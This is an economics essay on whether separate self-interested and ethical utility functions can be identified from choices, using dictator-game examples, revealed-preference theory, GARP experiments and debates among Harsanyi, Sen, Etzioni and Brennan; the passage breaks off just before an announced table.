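# Can separate self-interested and ethical utilities be recovered from choices?

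## Two utilities in one person, and what choice data contain

Economists describe a person's choices with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person would choose over others. Most people care to some degree about what happens to others and about acting rightly. Some writers model this with two utility functions for each person, one self-interested and one ethical, and a rule for deciding between them. Others use a single function that also depends on how other people fare. An analyst's ability to tell which description is correct, and to recover the two functions if there are two, depends on what kind of choices the analyst can observe.

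Suppose a person receives $10, may give any part of it to a stranger, and gives $4. (Experimenters call this a dictator game.) On the first account, the giver has two views of how to split the money. Keeping all $10 is best for the giver, but the giver thinks $5 each is fair, and giving $4 is a compromise closer to the fair split. On the second account, the giver has a single view. The giver likes having money, also likes the stranger to have some, and likes a split of $6 and $4 best.

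Some notation makes the accounts precise. Let x be the dollars the giver keeps and y the dollars the stranger ends up with. *Self-interested utility*, S, ranks outcomes by what they are worth to the chooser alone. *Ethical utility*, E, ranks them by what the chooser judges right or impartially best. A *mixing rule* turns S and E into a choice, and a *divided-self model* puts S, E and a mixing rule inside one person. The simplest mixing rule is the weighted sum

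λS + (1 − λ)E

in which the *mixing weight* λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on self-interest. A *single-utility model* has one function, W, which may contain *other-regarding terms*, meaning parts that depend on what other people receive.

Suppose S = ln x, so that each further dollar is worth less than the last, and E = ½ ln x + ½ ln y, which averages the same measure over the two people. The weighted sum is then highest at a gift of 5(1 − λ) dollars, so a gift of $4 means λ = 0.2. Other rules for combining the same S and E give different behaviour. A person who treats ethics as a constraint might insist on giving at least $4 and keep the rest. A person who switches at random, following S on some days and E on others, would give either nothing or $5.

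### The divided-self tradition

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished "subjective" from "ethical" preferences in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In his example of a conflict between them, someone morally disapproves of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him but still prefers it, or even fights for it. Harsanyi found this regrettable but not illogical.

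He gave the ethical function a definite form in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A man who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he has to choose between social systems as if he had the same chance of landing in each of the n positions in society. A rational person in that situation maximises expected utility, which here is the average

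E = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where Uⱼ is the utility of whoever occupies position j. The $10 case has two positions. If both people value money alike and each further dollar matters less, the average is highest at $5 each, which is why the example above used that form of E.

Harsanyi's other function, the subjective one, is closer to W than to S. (He used the letter W for his ethical function.) He wrote that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, since they favour family and friends, as well as the person himself, over strangers. His 1955 paper even counted as "subjective" a class of preferences that include ethical considerations. Anyone who reads his pair as "selfish versus moral" will therefore misplace part of a person's concern for others. He also gave no rule for combining the two functions. On his account, moral preferences may or may not have much influence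 on everyday behaviour, and they guide a person's thinking in the possibly very rare moments when he forces himself to be impartial.

Impartiality is an assumption about E, and others have relaxed it. *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* (Kaneko and Nzitat, 2007) gives each person private preferences and separate ethical ones, and lets the ethical ones rest on that person's own, possibly false, beliefs about what others want. Such a person may give weight only to relatives or neighbours. If the giver of the $4 is like this, their E may give the stranger no weight. An analyst who assumes that E peaks at $5 has assumed much of what they are trying to recover from the choice.

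In the theory of revealed preference, an observer who sees someone choose one option and reject another calls the first "preferred", and utility is just a numerical record of such preferences. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) points out that, under this definition, a consistent egoist, a consistent altruist and a consistent class militant all appear to maximise their own utility. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen wrote that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do, and describe what he actually does. He doubted that one ordering could do all of this.

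Sen then divided concern for others into *sympathy* and *commitment*. You feel sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, and you show commitment if knowing about it leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act to stop it. Only sympathy is part of the person's own welfare. To represent moral judgement, Sen proposed a ranking of rankings, in which a person orders whole preference orderings by which it would be better to have. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on Sen's paper, illustrates this with someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. The second utility in Sen's scheme therefore ranks motives rather than outcomes, and the scheme has no formula for how far the person lives up to that ranking. The commentary also reports Sen's objection to Harsanyi that two orderings give no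 basis for choosing when they conflict, which partly applies to rankings of rankings too.

In *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception* (1986), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that people pursue at least two irreducible utilities, pleasure and morality, and that the sense of having met a moral obligation is separate from all other satisfactions. Rowen and Dietrich (2004), in *Incorporating Ethics into Economics*, explain his contrast as one between satisfaction and affirmation. Religious fasting, for example, may give affirmation without being enjoyable. Etzioni's abstract gives no rate at which a person trades morality against pleasure, and he resisted the search for a common denominator because he thought it would lead back to one overarching utility.

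In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1984), the political scientist Howard Margolis describes each person as having two selves, one selfish and one group-oriented. Of these proposals, only his includes a rule for allocating resources between the two, which he calls Darwinian. He wanted to explain why people volunteer, donate, and vote even though a single vote hardly matters.

### One function with other people in it

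The single-utility alternative has several standard forms, which differ in what it is about other people that counts. An *altruist* values the other person's outcome:

W = ln x + a ln y

Someone with *inequity aversion* dislikes gaps between people. In the version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, with one penalty for being behind and another for being ahead,

W = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

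The third form, *warm glow*, is the economist James Andreoni's term for satisfaction from the act of giving. If g is the amount the chooser personally gives,

W = ln x + c ln g

In the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion, $4 is never the single best gift. While the giver is ahead, each dollar given costs the giver $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so the giver shares equally if β is above one half and keeps everything if it is below. At exactly one half, every gift from nothing to $5 is equally good. *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange* classes this model among "fairness-kinked" preferences, in which a person keeps to a rule such as an even split over a range of rates at which one person's money trades for the other's. A smoother version that penalizes the square of the gap can make $4 the best gift.

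The table sets each form's parameter so that the gift is $4, then shows what the same person would give if the stranger already had $2 from another source.

| Form | W | Gift if the stranger starts with $0 | Gift if the stranger starts with $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | ln x + ⅔ ln y | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| Inequity aversion (squared) | x − ⅛(x − y)² | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Warm glow | ln x + ⅔ ln g | $4.00 | $4.00 |

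Two models are *observationally equivalent* on a kind of data if they allow exactly the same data of that kind, though other kinds of data may distinguish them. The altruist and the warm-glow giver are equivalent on all gifts to strangers who start with nothing, because y and g are then the same number. Observing more of these gifts doesn't help distinguish them, but one gift to a stranger who starts with $2 is enough. Altruism and squared inequity aversion are easier to distinguish. If the pot is raised to $20 and the stranger starts with nothing, the altruist gives $8 while the inequity-averse person gives $9.

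How much of ethics a single utility function can represent depends on what "utility" means. Rowen and Dietrich distinguish doing right simply because it is right from doing right partly because one benefits, and they argue that a single-utility framework can account only for the second. Their argument works if utility means some benefit to the chooser. But they also discuss a definition from the philosopher John Broome, in which utility is whatever represents a person's preferences, self-interested or not. A utility function in this sense can represent either kind of act if the person's choices are consistent, but one cannot tell from the function which kind of act it was.

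### What a choice record holds

A *menu* is the set of options from which a person chooses. If the giver can divide the $10 to the cent, the menu has 1,001 splits. An ordinary choice record contains only the menu and the option chosen, here the split of $6 and $4. An analyst can infer from it that the giver ranked this split at least as high as each of the other 1,000, but not whether the giver would have preferred to give $3 or $5 if $4 had been unavailable.

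The record also omits any ranking on which the giver did not act. If the giver judged $5 to be right but gave less, the record does not show that judgement separately. It also omits the giver's reasons. Rowen and Dietrich describe an adult who jumps into a river to save a drowning child. The jump looks the same whether the child is a stranger, whom the rescuer may save only because it is right, or the rescuer's daughter, whose survival also benefits the rescuer.

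Adding a measure of the giver's welfare to choice data may not distinguish sympathy from commitment. On Peacock's reading in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (2019), the two differ in the reason that moves the person, whatever welfare the person expects from the choice. Someone can give out of commitment and feel better for it, and a test that counted happier givers as sympathetic and poorer, no happier givers as committed would misclassify that person. Sen concluded that evidence of commitment could not come from observing choices alone and had to draw on other sources, including introspection and discussion.

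More choices of the same kind help with some of this. Data *identify* a component of a model if only one value of that component, up to a stated rescaling, fits an unlimited supply of such data. Given the altruist's formula above, a single gift of $4 identifies a, since only a = ⅔ produces it. The formula supplies nearly all of that information. An analyst who does not assume logarithms can fit the same gift with many curves and many values of a, and needs choices from many different budgets to narrow them down.

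The phrase "up to a stated rescaling" is needed because choices never fix a utility function completely. If options are certain, any transformation of the function that keeps the options in the same order fits the same choices. Choices between gambles reveal more, but they still leave the zero point and the unit arbitrary. Kaneko and Nzitat state the standard theorem that two expected-utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

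This freedom is harmless for a single function W, but in a weighted sum the weight depends on the units. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that the mean of people's utilities and their sum define the same social welfare function, apart from an "irrelevant proportionality constant". The constant does not affect how E ranks outcomes, but it does affect λ. If the sum, E = ln x + ln y, replaces the average in the $10 example, the same $4 gift from the same person implies λ = ⅓ instead of 0.2. A claim that somebody is "20 per cent selfish" therefore has no meaning unless the analyst states how S and E are scaled, and two people's weights are comparable only on a common scale.

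### Why anyone wants the two apart

One reason is prediction. If being unobserved raises the giver's λ from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves S and E unchanged, the gift in the averaged version of the example falls from $4 to $2.50. An analyst who knows S and E can infer the new weight from that one gift and forecast the person's other unobserved choices. An analyst who has only W from the observed condition can see that it no longer fits, but has to estimate a new W.

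Another is welfare. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". If the $4 came from sympathy, the stranger's gain is part of the giver's own welfare, and W is a reasonable measure of it. If it came from commitment, the giver is $4 poorer, and S is the better measure. A government that adds up everyone's utility and uses W for a committed giver counts the stranger's $4 once for the stranger and again for a giver who got nothing from it. Harsanyi wanted to correct people's choices before using them as a guide to welfare. He distinguished manifest preferences, which behaviour shows, from the true preferences a person would have with full information and careful reasoning. That correction removes mistakes but not ethics, since a well-informed giver may still give $4.

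Anyone who builds a machine that learns people's preferences from their behavior faces the same decision. Such a machine might watch the giver for a while and then divide the money on the giver's behalf. If it serves S, it keeps all $10 for the giver; if it serves E, it gives away $5; and if it serves W, it continues to give $4. Past gifts are enough to serve W as long as circumstances stay the same, but to serve S or E, the designer needs to separate the two.

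## Why a fixed weighted sum cannot be told from one utility

If the mixing weight λ never changes, choices cannot show whether a person has two utilities or one. The weighted sum of S and E is itself a utility function, so a person with both utilities chooses exactly as someone with only that function would. An analyst can still separate S from E by assuming something about them, but the resulting split depends on the assumptions.

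### The equivalence

Let z stand for an outcome, such as the split of $6 and $4. A divided self with a fixed λ gives each outcome the score

W(z) = λS(z) + (1 − λ)E(z)

and picks the outcome on the menu with the highest score. A person whose only utility function is W does the same. They agree on every menu, including menus where several options tie, so the two models are observationally equivalent on menu choices.

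The equivalence also runs the other way. Take someone with any single utility function W, pick any function at all for S and any λ below 1, and set

E(z) = [W(z) − λS(z)] / (1 − λ)

Putting this E into the weighted sum gives back W. Anyone with a single utility can therefore also be described in infinitely many ways as having separate self-interested and ethical utilities, and some of these descriptions are absurd. For example, a completely selfish person has W = x, but the formula lets us describe their self-interest as the stranger's money (S = y) and their ethics as E = 2x − y, with the two counting equally. None of the person's choices will contradict this description. An analyst who rejects it is relying on an idea of self-interest and ethics that did not come from the choices.

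Choices between gambles don't help. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so the divided self ranks gambles by the expected value of W, just as someone with the single utility W would. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help either. In a random utility model, where choice probabilities come from utility plus a random error, the same W and the same error give the same probabilities.

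A single function W also fits if the weight varies, as long as the weight depends only on the outcome. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.9 on self-interest when they end up with less than $5, and 0.5 otherwise, with S = x and E = y. Having $4 while the stranger has $6 scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2, and the reverse split scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Each outcome has one score, so W can equal that score, though W jumps at x = $5. A fixed ethical constraint also reduces to one function. For the person who insists on giving at least $4 and keeps the rest, W equals x, with a large penalty subtracted if the gift is below $4.

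The equivalence can fail if the weight depends on something outside the outcome, such as the other options on the menu. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, discusses Sen's example of a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100, 80 and 60 grams, the guest takes 80. If someone else has already taken the 100-gram slice, the guest takes 60. No function of slice size alone fits both choices, but a function that also counts whether a slice is the largest on the plate does. Isaac argues that the analyst has to decide how to describe the options, and that a bad description can make a consistent person look inconsistent. But an analyst who includes every feature of the situation in the "outcome" can always find a W that fits, and that W will predict nothing about new situations.

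### Three accounts of one person

Suppose an analyst has watched someone choose from a great many menus and knows that

W = x + 0.4y

This person values a dollar in the stranger's hands as much as 40 cents in their own. If an experimenter tops up gifts, the person gives when the stranger receives more than $2.50 for each dollar given, because 0.4 × 2.50 = 1.

Assume that self-interest is just the person's own money, S = x. At least three ideas of what the person thinks right still fit:

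- Equal concern, E = x + y, fits with λ = 0.6, since 0.6x + 0.4(x + y) = x + 0.4y.
- Concern for the stranger alone, E = y, fits with λ ≈ 0.71. The weighted sum is then about 0.71x + 0.29y, which is x + 0.4y after rescaling.
- Double concern for the stranger, E = x + 2y, fits with λ = 0.8, since 0.8x + 0.2(x + 2y) = x + 0.4y.

Any E of the form x + ky with k above 0.4 also fits, with λ = 1 − 0.4/k. If S need not equal x, even more combinations fit. For example, an envious self-interest, S = x − 0.2y, fits with equal concern, E = x + y, at λ = 0.5.

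The three accounts predict the same choices as long as λ is fixed. Suppose something then halves λ without changing S or E, such as having to explain each decision to a friend. The table shows the new W under each account and how much the stranger must receive, per dollar the person gives up, before the person is willing to give. The last column shows the same amount for someone who acts on E alone.

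| Ethical utility E | λ that fits the data | W after λ halves | Needed per $1 given, after λ halves | Needed per $1 given, on E alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0.60 | x + 0.7y | more than $1.43 | more than $1.00 |
| y | 0.71 | x + 1.8y | more than $0.56 | any amount |
| x + 2y | 0.80 | x + 1.2y | more than $0.83 | more than $0.50 |

With ordinary gifts, where the stranger gets exactly what the person gives up, equal concern predicts that the person will still keep everything after λ halves, while the other two accounts predict that the person will give everything away. If the experimenter takes 30 cents of each dollar given, only the person who cares about no one but the stranger still gives.

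The accounts also differ on what the person should do according to their own ethics. Under equal concern, every way of dividing $10 is equally good, because x + y is always $10. Under the other two ethics, the person should give away all of it. Someone who wanted to help this person live up to their own ethics would need to know which E the person had, and the original choices don't show that.

Part of the disagreement in the table comes from units, since λ depends on how S and E are scaled. If equal concern is written as ½x + ½y, halving λ gives x + 0.65y instead of the table's x + 0.7y. Halving the ratio λ/(1 − λ) avoids this problem, because rescaling E multiplies the ratio by the same constant before and after the change. The three accounts then predict x + 0.57y, x + 0.8y and x + 0.67y, so they still disagree, though by less.

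An experimenter might hope to settle the matter by changing the weight and looking at the result. Suppose the person's new choices reveal W = x + 0.7y. That matches equal concern if λ halved. But concern for the stranger alone also fits if λ fell from 0.71 to 0.59, and double concern fits if it fell from 0.8 to 0.65. The experiment separates the accounts only if the experimenter knows how far λ moved. (With more kinds of outcome than two sums of money, several such functions with S and E as shared components can say more.)

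### What assumptions can buy

Economists often get further by assuming something about the form of S and E. A natural pair of assumptions is that self-interest depends only on the chooser's own money, and that ethics values each person's money by the same curve:

S = s(x) and E = e(x) + e(y)

The weighted sum then splits into a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y:

W = A(x) + B(y)

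An analyst can test for this split. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) uses a condition adapted from a 1965 theorem by Peter Fishburn. Suppose one coin flip gives both people $10 or both people nothing, and another gives $10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each person has an even chance of $10 under either flip. Someone who is indifferent between these flips, and between every other pair of gambles that give each person the same chances, has a utility function that splits into A and B. Someone who dislikes inequality will prefer the flip that gives both people the same amount, and their utility function won't split. Once the scale of W is fixed, the theorem determines A and B up to a constant that can be moved from one to the other.

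Given the split, the analyst can match the parts:

A(x) = λs(x) + (1 − λ)e(x)

B(y) = (1 − λ)e(y)

B comes entirely from ethics, because S ignores the stranger. And since E uses the same curve for both people, B also tells the analyst how much of A is ethical. Subtracting that part leaves self-interest. Up to constants,

(1 − λ)e = B and λs = A − B

So choices identify the shapes of s and e but not λ, because B could be a large e with a small weight or a small e with a large weight.

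For example, suppose choices reveal W = 0.1x + ln x + ln y. Then B is ln y and A − B is 0.1x. Each further dollar adds less to this person's ethical utility but the same amount to their self-interested utility, and out of $10 they give about $3.82. The analyst can now work out that the person would keep all $10 if they followed only S and give $5 if they followed only E. That may be all a designer needs for a machine that has to serve S or E.

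The combined utility is not enough to predict what happens when λ changes. The same choices fit both λ = 0.5, with s = 0.2x and e = 2 ln x, and λ = 0.9, with s = x/9 and e = 10 ln x. Halving λ gives a predicted gift of about $4.59 in the first case and $4.89 in the second. Halving the ratio λ/(1 − λ) instead gives $4.38 in both cases. A forecast therefore requires a scale-free measure of how much the weight changed, but not λ itself.

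Mori calls A "self-regarding" and B "other-regarding", which is a reasonable reading of the formula, but A is not the same as S. In this example, A also includes ln x, the person's ethical concern for themselves as one of the two people affected. When the stranger has nothing at stake, the ln x term makes this person prefer a certain $5 to a coin flip between $1 and $9, although the two are equally good under S alone. A is the right function for Mori's question, which is what society should defer to when only one person's outcome is at issue. An analyst who wants S has to subtract B first.

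A further assumption delivers λ. Suppose s = e, so that the chooser's self-interest values money by the very curve that ethics applies to everyone. Then A = e and B = (1 − λ)e, and

B/A = 1 − λ

Because of the free constants, the analyst should compare changes in B and A, not their levels. With W = x + 0.4y, B/A is 0.4, so λ is 0.6. This is again the equal-concern account, which the analyst has picked out of the three by assuming that E weights the two people equally and that a dollar is worth as much in S as in E.

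Each part of the assumption can be wrong without any change in the choices. Here is what happens to the true λ when W is still x + 0.4y and the analyst reports 0.6:

| What is actually the case | S | E | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | x | x + y | 0.60 |
| The chooser thinks the stranger's need is greater | x | x + 2y | 0.80 |
| The chooser enjoys the stranger's good fortune | x + 0.1y | x + y | 0.67 |
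| Self-interest counts a dollar as two units, ethics as one | 2x | x + y | 0.43 |

I think the greater-need case is the most worrying in practice, because experimenters often pair people with poorer recipients, and many people think that difference matters morally. Conversely, a chooser who earned the money may think they deserve more of it, so E itself favours x. The enjoyment case is Sen's sympathy, which belongs to the chooser's own welfare and so to S. Shame causes similar trouble, since a person who gives only to avoid feeling ashamed will have a positive B but no concern for the stranger.

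By contrast, when self-interest counts a dollar as two units, there may be no fact for the analyst to get wrong. Setting s = e chooses the scale, so λ = 0.6 depends on both that choice and the person.

Data can refute parts of this scheme. If A and B have different shapes, as they do when W = 0.1x + ln x + ln y, then s and e are not the same curve. If S increases with the chooser's own money, A − B must increase too. A person with W = x + 1.2y fails that test, because A − B is then −0.2x. The utility of someone who values the stranger's dollar above their own can't be a mixture of plain self-interest and equal concern, whatever the weight. But W = x + 0.4y passes both tests in all four rows of the table.

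### When the data are only purchases

So far the analyst has seen choices that move money between the chooser and a stranger. Most of the choices economists observe are purchases, which give less information about concern for others, because people who care a great deal about others can make exactly the same purchases as people who care about nobody.

Suppose the chooser spends $20 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. Let a and o be the quantities, and let

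W = ln a + ln o + 0.4y

The best purchase is 10 apples and 5 oranges, and it remains the best if the 0.4 becomes 0, 1.8 or minus 1. Nothing the chooser buys at the greengrocer affects y, so the term in y adds the same amount to every basket. The data in the earlier example at least determined W, but here they don't, so the analyst can't tell whether W contains an other-regarding term.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, work out how general this is. They let each person care about what everyone else consumes, and even about what everyone else could have afforded. They then ask when a person's purchases will depend only on prices and that person's own income, as a selfish person's would. Under standard technical conditions, including that purchases respond smoothly to prices and income, the answer is that this happens exactly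 when utility has the form

V(m(own consumption), others' consumption, everyone's budgets)

with V increasing in m. The function m, which they call internal utility, ranks the person's own baskets. The condition, called *separability*, says that this ranking never depends on how other people are doing. V can otherwise be almost anything. The person can be generous, envious or spiteful.

An economy of such people therefore has the same competitive equilibria, with the same prices and purchases, as an economy of selfish people with the same m. This result covers many of the standard models of concern for others, including weighted sums of people's internal utilities and the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion.

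Separability is a strong condition. Someone who buys a large car because the neighbours have one does not have separable preferences, and their purchases could show that other people matter to them. The result also requires that people want more for themselves whatever others have. The squared version of inequity aversion from the $10 example, W = x − ⅛(x − y)², violates this requirement when the person is more than $4 ahead, because the guilt from a further dollar then outweighs its benefit. Such a person would leave money unspent, which an observer would notice.

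Ethical concerns can also reach the market through boycotts. Isaac mentions some in which demand for beer, fruit and newspapers shifted with news about labour practices. A shopper who avoids grapes for the sake of the pickers is acting on ethics, and that choice shows up in the sales figures. But an analyst who fits m to those figures will conclude that the shopper has stopped liking grapes. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would need to know about the news and have a reason to think it changed the shopper's view of the pickers but not the taste for grapes.

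The equivalence holds for behaviour but not for welfare. Suppose three rich people each have W = x + 0.4y, where x is their own income and y is the income of one poor person. None of them gives anything alone, because giving $1 lowers W by 1 and adds back only 0.4. But if all three give $1, the poor person gets $3 and each rich person's W rises by 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2. Everyone prefers this outcome, but no one can bring it about through their own purchases. Three selfish people would make the same purchases but would oppose the transfer. Dufwenberg and colleagues likewise find that competitive markets with such preferences need not be efficient, even though they are efficient when judged by internal utility alone.

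### Brennan, Lutz and the case for one ordering

If two utilities with a fixed weight are the same as one, an economist may reasonably ask why the second is needed. In *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks* (1989), Timothy Brennan raised this kind of objection to the multiple-utility proposals of the 1980s. He starts from what he calls the single utility assumption, that a person can rank all the actions open to them. He gives two reasons for its appeal. First, it is hard to see what choosing would mean for someone who couldn't rank the alternatives. Second, economists call a change efficient if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, which requires that each person can compare the world before with the world after.

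The point about choosing counts against a theory that offers two utilities but no rule for combining them, such as Etzioni's, which says only that people balance pleasure and morality. It does not count against the three divided selves in the worked example. Each has two utilities but can still rank every outcome, because the weight combines S and E into W. Isaac adds that a theory that predicts choices has to say how conflicting motives produce a choice, and that doing so makes the motives commensurable, which is all a single utility function requires. On this view, Etzioni cannot have a theory of choice while keeping the motives irreducible.

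Musialik and Musialik (2017), in *Koncepcje użyteczności wielokrotnej*, a Polish review of the debate, reply that nobody has proved that choosing between incommensurable motives is impossible. They suggest that a proof would have to come from decision theory with several criteria. I think Isaac's argument still holds for the cases that matter here. If the person's choices are consistent, some W describes them, whether or not the person felt they were weighing anything. If the choices are inconsistent, no W describes them, and neither does a fixed weighted sum.

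Brennan's argument from efficiency is less convincing. Musialik and Musialik point out that two orderings can each be coherent, so having both doesn't prevent anyone from comparing the world before and after a change. Suppose a programme takes $1 from the person with W = x + 0.4y and delivers $3 to a stranger who cares only about money. The stranger gains $3. The giver gains 0.20 measured by W, which makes both better off, but loses $1 measured by S. Each ordering gives a clear answer, and the economist has to decide which one measures welfare.

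The choice of measure has large consequences. Mori reports that the economist Paul Milgrom argued for leaving concern for others out of welfare analysis, to avoid counting the recipient's consumption twice. Mori also describes a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio in a model where each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. If social welfare rises whenever anyone's total utility rises, the other-regarding parts determine social welfare almost entirely. Mori's own theorem reaches the opposite conclusion. If society defers to each person on matters that affect only that person, and people's preferences split into A and B as above, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of the A parts, and concern for others can affect only the weights. Both results depend on how utility is split into parts, which cannot be determined from a single W.

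Lutz replied to Brennan in *The Utility of Multiple Utility* (1993), and Brennan responded the same year with *The Futility of Multiple Utility*. Lutz cites Sen's work on plural utility and an essay on freedom of the will by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt holds that people have desires about their desires, an idea close to Sen's ranking of rankings.

This idea lets the second utility represent something that W can't. Imagine two people who both have W = x + 0.4y. One is content with that, and the other wishes they cared about strangers as much as about themselves. They make the same choices from every menu of outcomes, but their values differ. Etzioni raised an objection to this approach, which Musialik and Musialik also report. If the higher ranking ultimately decides the person's choices, it is their only utility. If it doesn't, it can't be detected from ordinary choices. The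 objection holds for choices between outcomes, but the two people might still differ in whether they commit themselves in advance. The person who wishes they cared more might sign up for a monthly donation that is hard to cancel, while the contented person would have no reason to.

As Isaac summarises it, Brennan's side also makes the broader claim that multiple utilities offer no gain over a single function with moral concerns added. The equivalence proof shows that this is right for a fixed weight, but it is less clear when the weight changes with circumstances. A single-utility economist can write W = x + θy and let θ be 0.4 in private and something else in public, which will fit whatever happens. But if S = x and E = x + y stay fixed, θ cannot exceed 1 in any circumstances. A person who valued a stranger's dollar at $1.20 in public would refute that model, whereas the economist who leaves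 θ free has made no such prediction.

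## Testing whether one utility function explains the choices

If the mixing weight changes from one choice to the next, a person's choices may not fit any single utility function. Economists have an exact test for whether choices fit one, and two well-known experiments applied it to giving. Most participants came fairly close to passing. But many people with separate self-interested and ethical utilities would pass too, and people fail for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. An analyst can learn more by looking for the specific pattern of choices that a given mixing rule would produce.

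### Two gifts that contradict each other

Suppose an experimenter lets someone share money with a stranger on two days. On Monday the person has $10, and each dollar they give up becomes $2 for the stranger. They keep all $10. On Tuesday they have $12, but each dollar they give up becomes only 50 cents for the stranger. They give up $6, which leaves them with $6 and the stranger with $3.

No utility function that increases with both people's money fits both choices. On Monday the person kept $10 and left the stranger nothing, although they could have kept $8.50 and left $3. Since $8.50 and $3 is better than $6 and $3, the function must rank $10 and nothing above $6 and $3. On Tuesday they kept $6 and left the stranger $3, although they could have kept all $12. Keeping $12 is better than keeping $10 when the stranger gets nothing, so the function must also rank $6 and $3 above $10 and nothing,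 which contradicts the first ranking.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one. An option is *directly revealed preferred* to everything else the person could have afforded when they chose it. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is *indirectly revealed preferred* to C. Longer chains work the same way. Choices satisfy GARP if, whenever A is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to B, the person could not have bought A with money to spare when they chose B.

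A computer can test whether one utility function explains the choices by drawing a dot for each decision and an arrow from one decision to another if the person could have afforded the second choice when making the first. The choices fail the test if the arrows form a loop in which at least one arrow points to a choice that would have left money over.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains the choices and some small change could always make the person better off. Without the condition about small changes, a utility function could explain any choices, because someone indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything. When a function meeting the condition exists, there is also one that is continuous, concave and increasing in both people's money.

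Passing GARP cannot show that someone wishes the stranger well, because a person who always keeps everything out of spite or indifference also passes. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) checked for spite with a separate task in which subjects could lower the value of everyone's tokens, including their own. They classed 23 per cent of those subjects as willing to lose money to reduce the other person's payoff.

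### What the giving experiments found

Andreoni and Miller gave 176 economics students a series of dictator games in which giving another student a dollar cost between 25 cents and $4. In one decision, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two points if passed to the other student. Each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for each student.

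In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) put the budgets on a computer screen, which let them collect 50 decisions from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. The subjects used a mouse to pick a point on a graph whose axes showed the tokens for themselves and for an anonymous person.

Both studies measured how bad the violations were with an *efficiency index*. It is the largest fraction to which an analyst can shrink every budget so that the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means that the choices are consistent or almost consistent. The person with the Monday and Tuesday budgets scores about 0.83, because the $10 they turned down on Tuesday was 83 per cent of that day's budget.

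| | Andreoni and Miller | Fisman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 176 | 76 |
| Budgets per subject | 8 (11 in one session) | 50 |
| Subjects with no violation | 158 (90%) | 8 (11%) |
| Subjects with an index of at least 0.95 | 173 (98%) | 41 (54%) |
| Simulated random choosers who violate GARP | 78% (95% with 11 budgets) | 100% |

Much of the difference between the studies comes from the number of decisions, since more budgets give a person more chances to contradict themselves. Fisman and colleagues simulated people who choose at random and found that their index averaged 0.60 on 50 budgets but 0.91 on eight. An index of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that someone is maximising anything if they faced eight budgets, but strong evidence if they faced 50. On 50 budgets, only 12 of the 25,000 simulated people had an index above 0.90, compared with 54 of the 76 real people.

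The eight Berkeley students with no consistency violations kept everything in every decision, so their choices don't show how they weigh a stranger's money against their own. For the people who did give, the evidence is that one utility function approximately fits their choices.

### Why neither result settles the matter

The person with the Monday and Tuesday budgets could be a divided self who follows only S on Monday and only E on Tuesday. With E = ½ ln x + ½ ln y, as in the $10 example, the ethical choice is to spend half the budget on each person, which gives $6 and $3 on Tuesday.

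If the person instead follows E on Monday and S on Tuesday, they keep $5 and the stranger gets $10 on Monday, and they keep all $12 on Tuesday. These choices satisfy GARP because neither outcome was affordable on the other day. The person has the same two utilities as before, so whether they pass depends on which utility they follow on which budget. If λ never changes, they pass on all budgets, because a weighted sum with fixed weights is a single utility function.

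Experiments also make the test easier to pass by keeping the circumstances constant. Each subject made all their decisions in one sitting, with the same degree of anonymity. Andreoni and Miller wrote that preferences might change with things like anonymity or the framing of the decision, but left this for later work. An analyst could test the same people in private and in public, then pool the two sets of choices. If each set passes alone but the pooled set fails, something changed between the settings. λ may have changed, or people may have a single utility function in which being seen to give is part of the outcome.

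Failing is no more conclusive, because people also contradict themselves when nothing ethical is at stake. Andreoni and Miller report that in Reinhard Sippel's experiments of 1997, where people chose among eight goods such as Coca-Cola and video games, 95 per cent of subjects violated GARP. Someone who misreads a price or slips with the mouse can produce the same violation as someone who is torn between two utilities. The efficiency index doesn't help, since it measures the size of a contradiction and not its cause. Andreoni and Miller's most inconsistent subject scored 0.83, the same as the divided person in the example, and nothing in the score shows whether that student was conflicted or confused. (Analysts can try to separate error from preference by fitting a model of both.)

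### Patterns that a mixing rule would leave

Short menus give sharper predictions than budgets. Suppose a person with $10 can keep it all, give $2, or give $5. Let S rank these options in that order, from best to worst, and let E rank them in reverse. The table shows what people with these rankings choose under four mixing rules. The rows with a weight use S = ln x and the same E as before.

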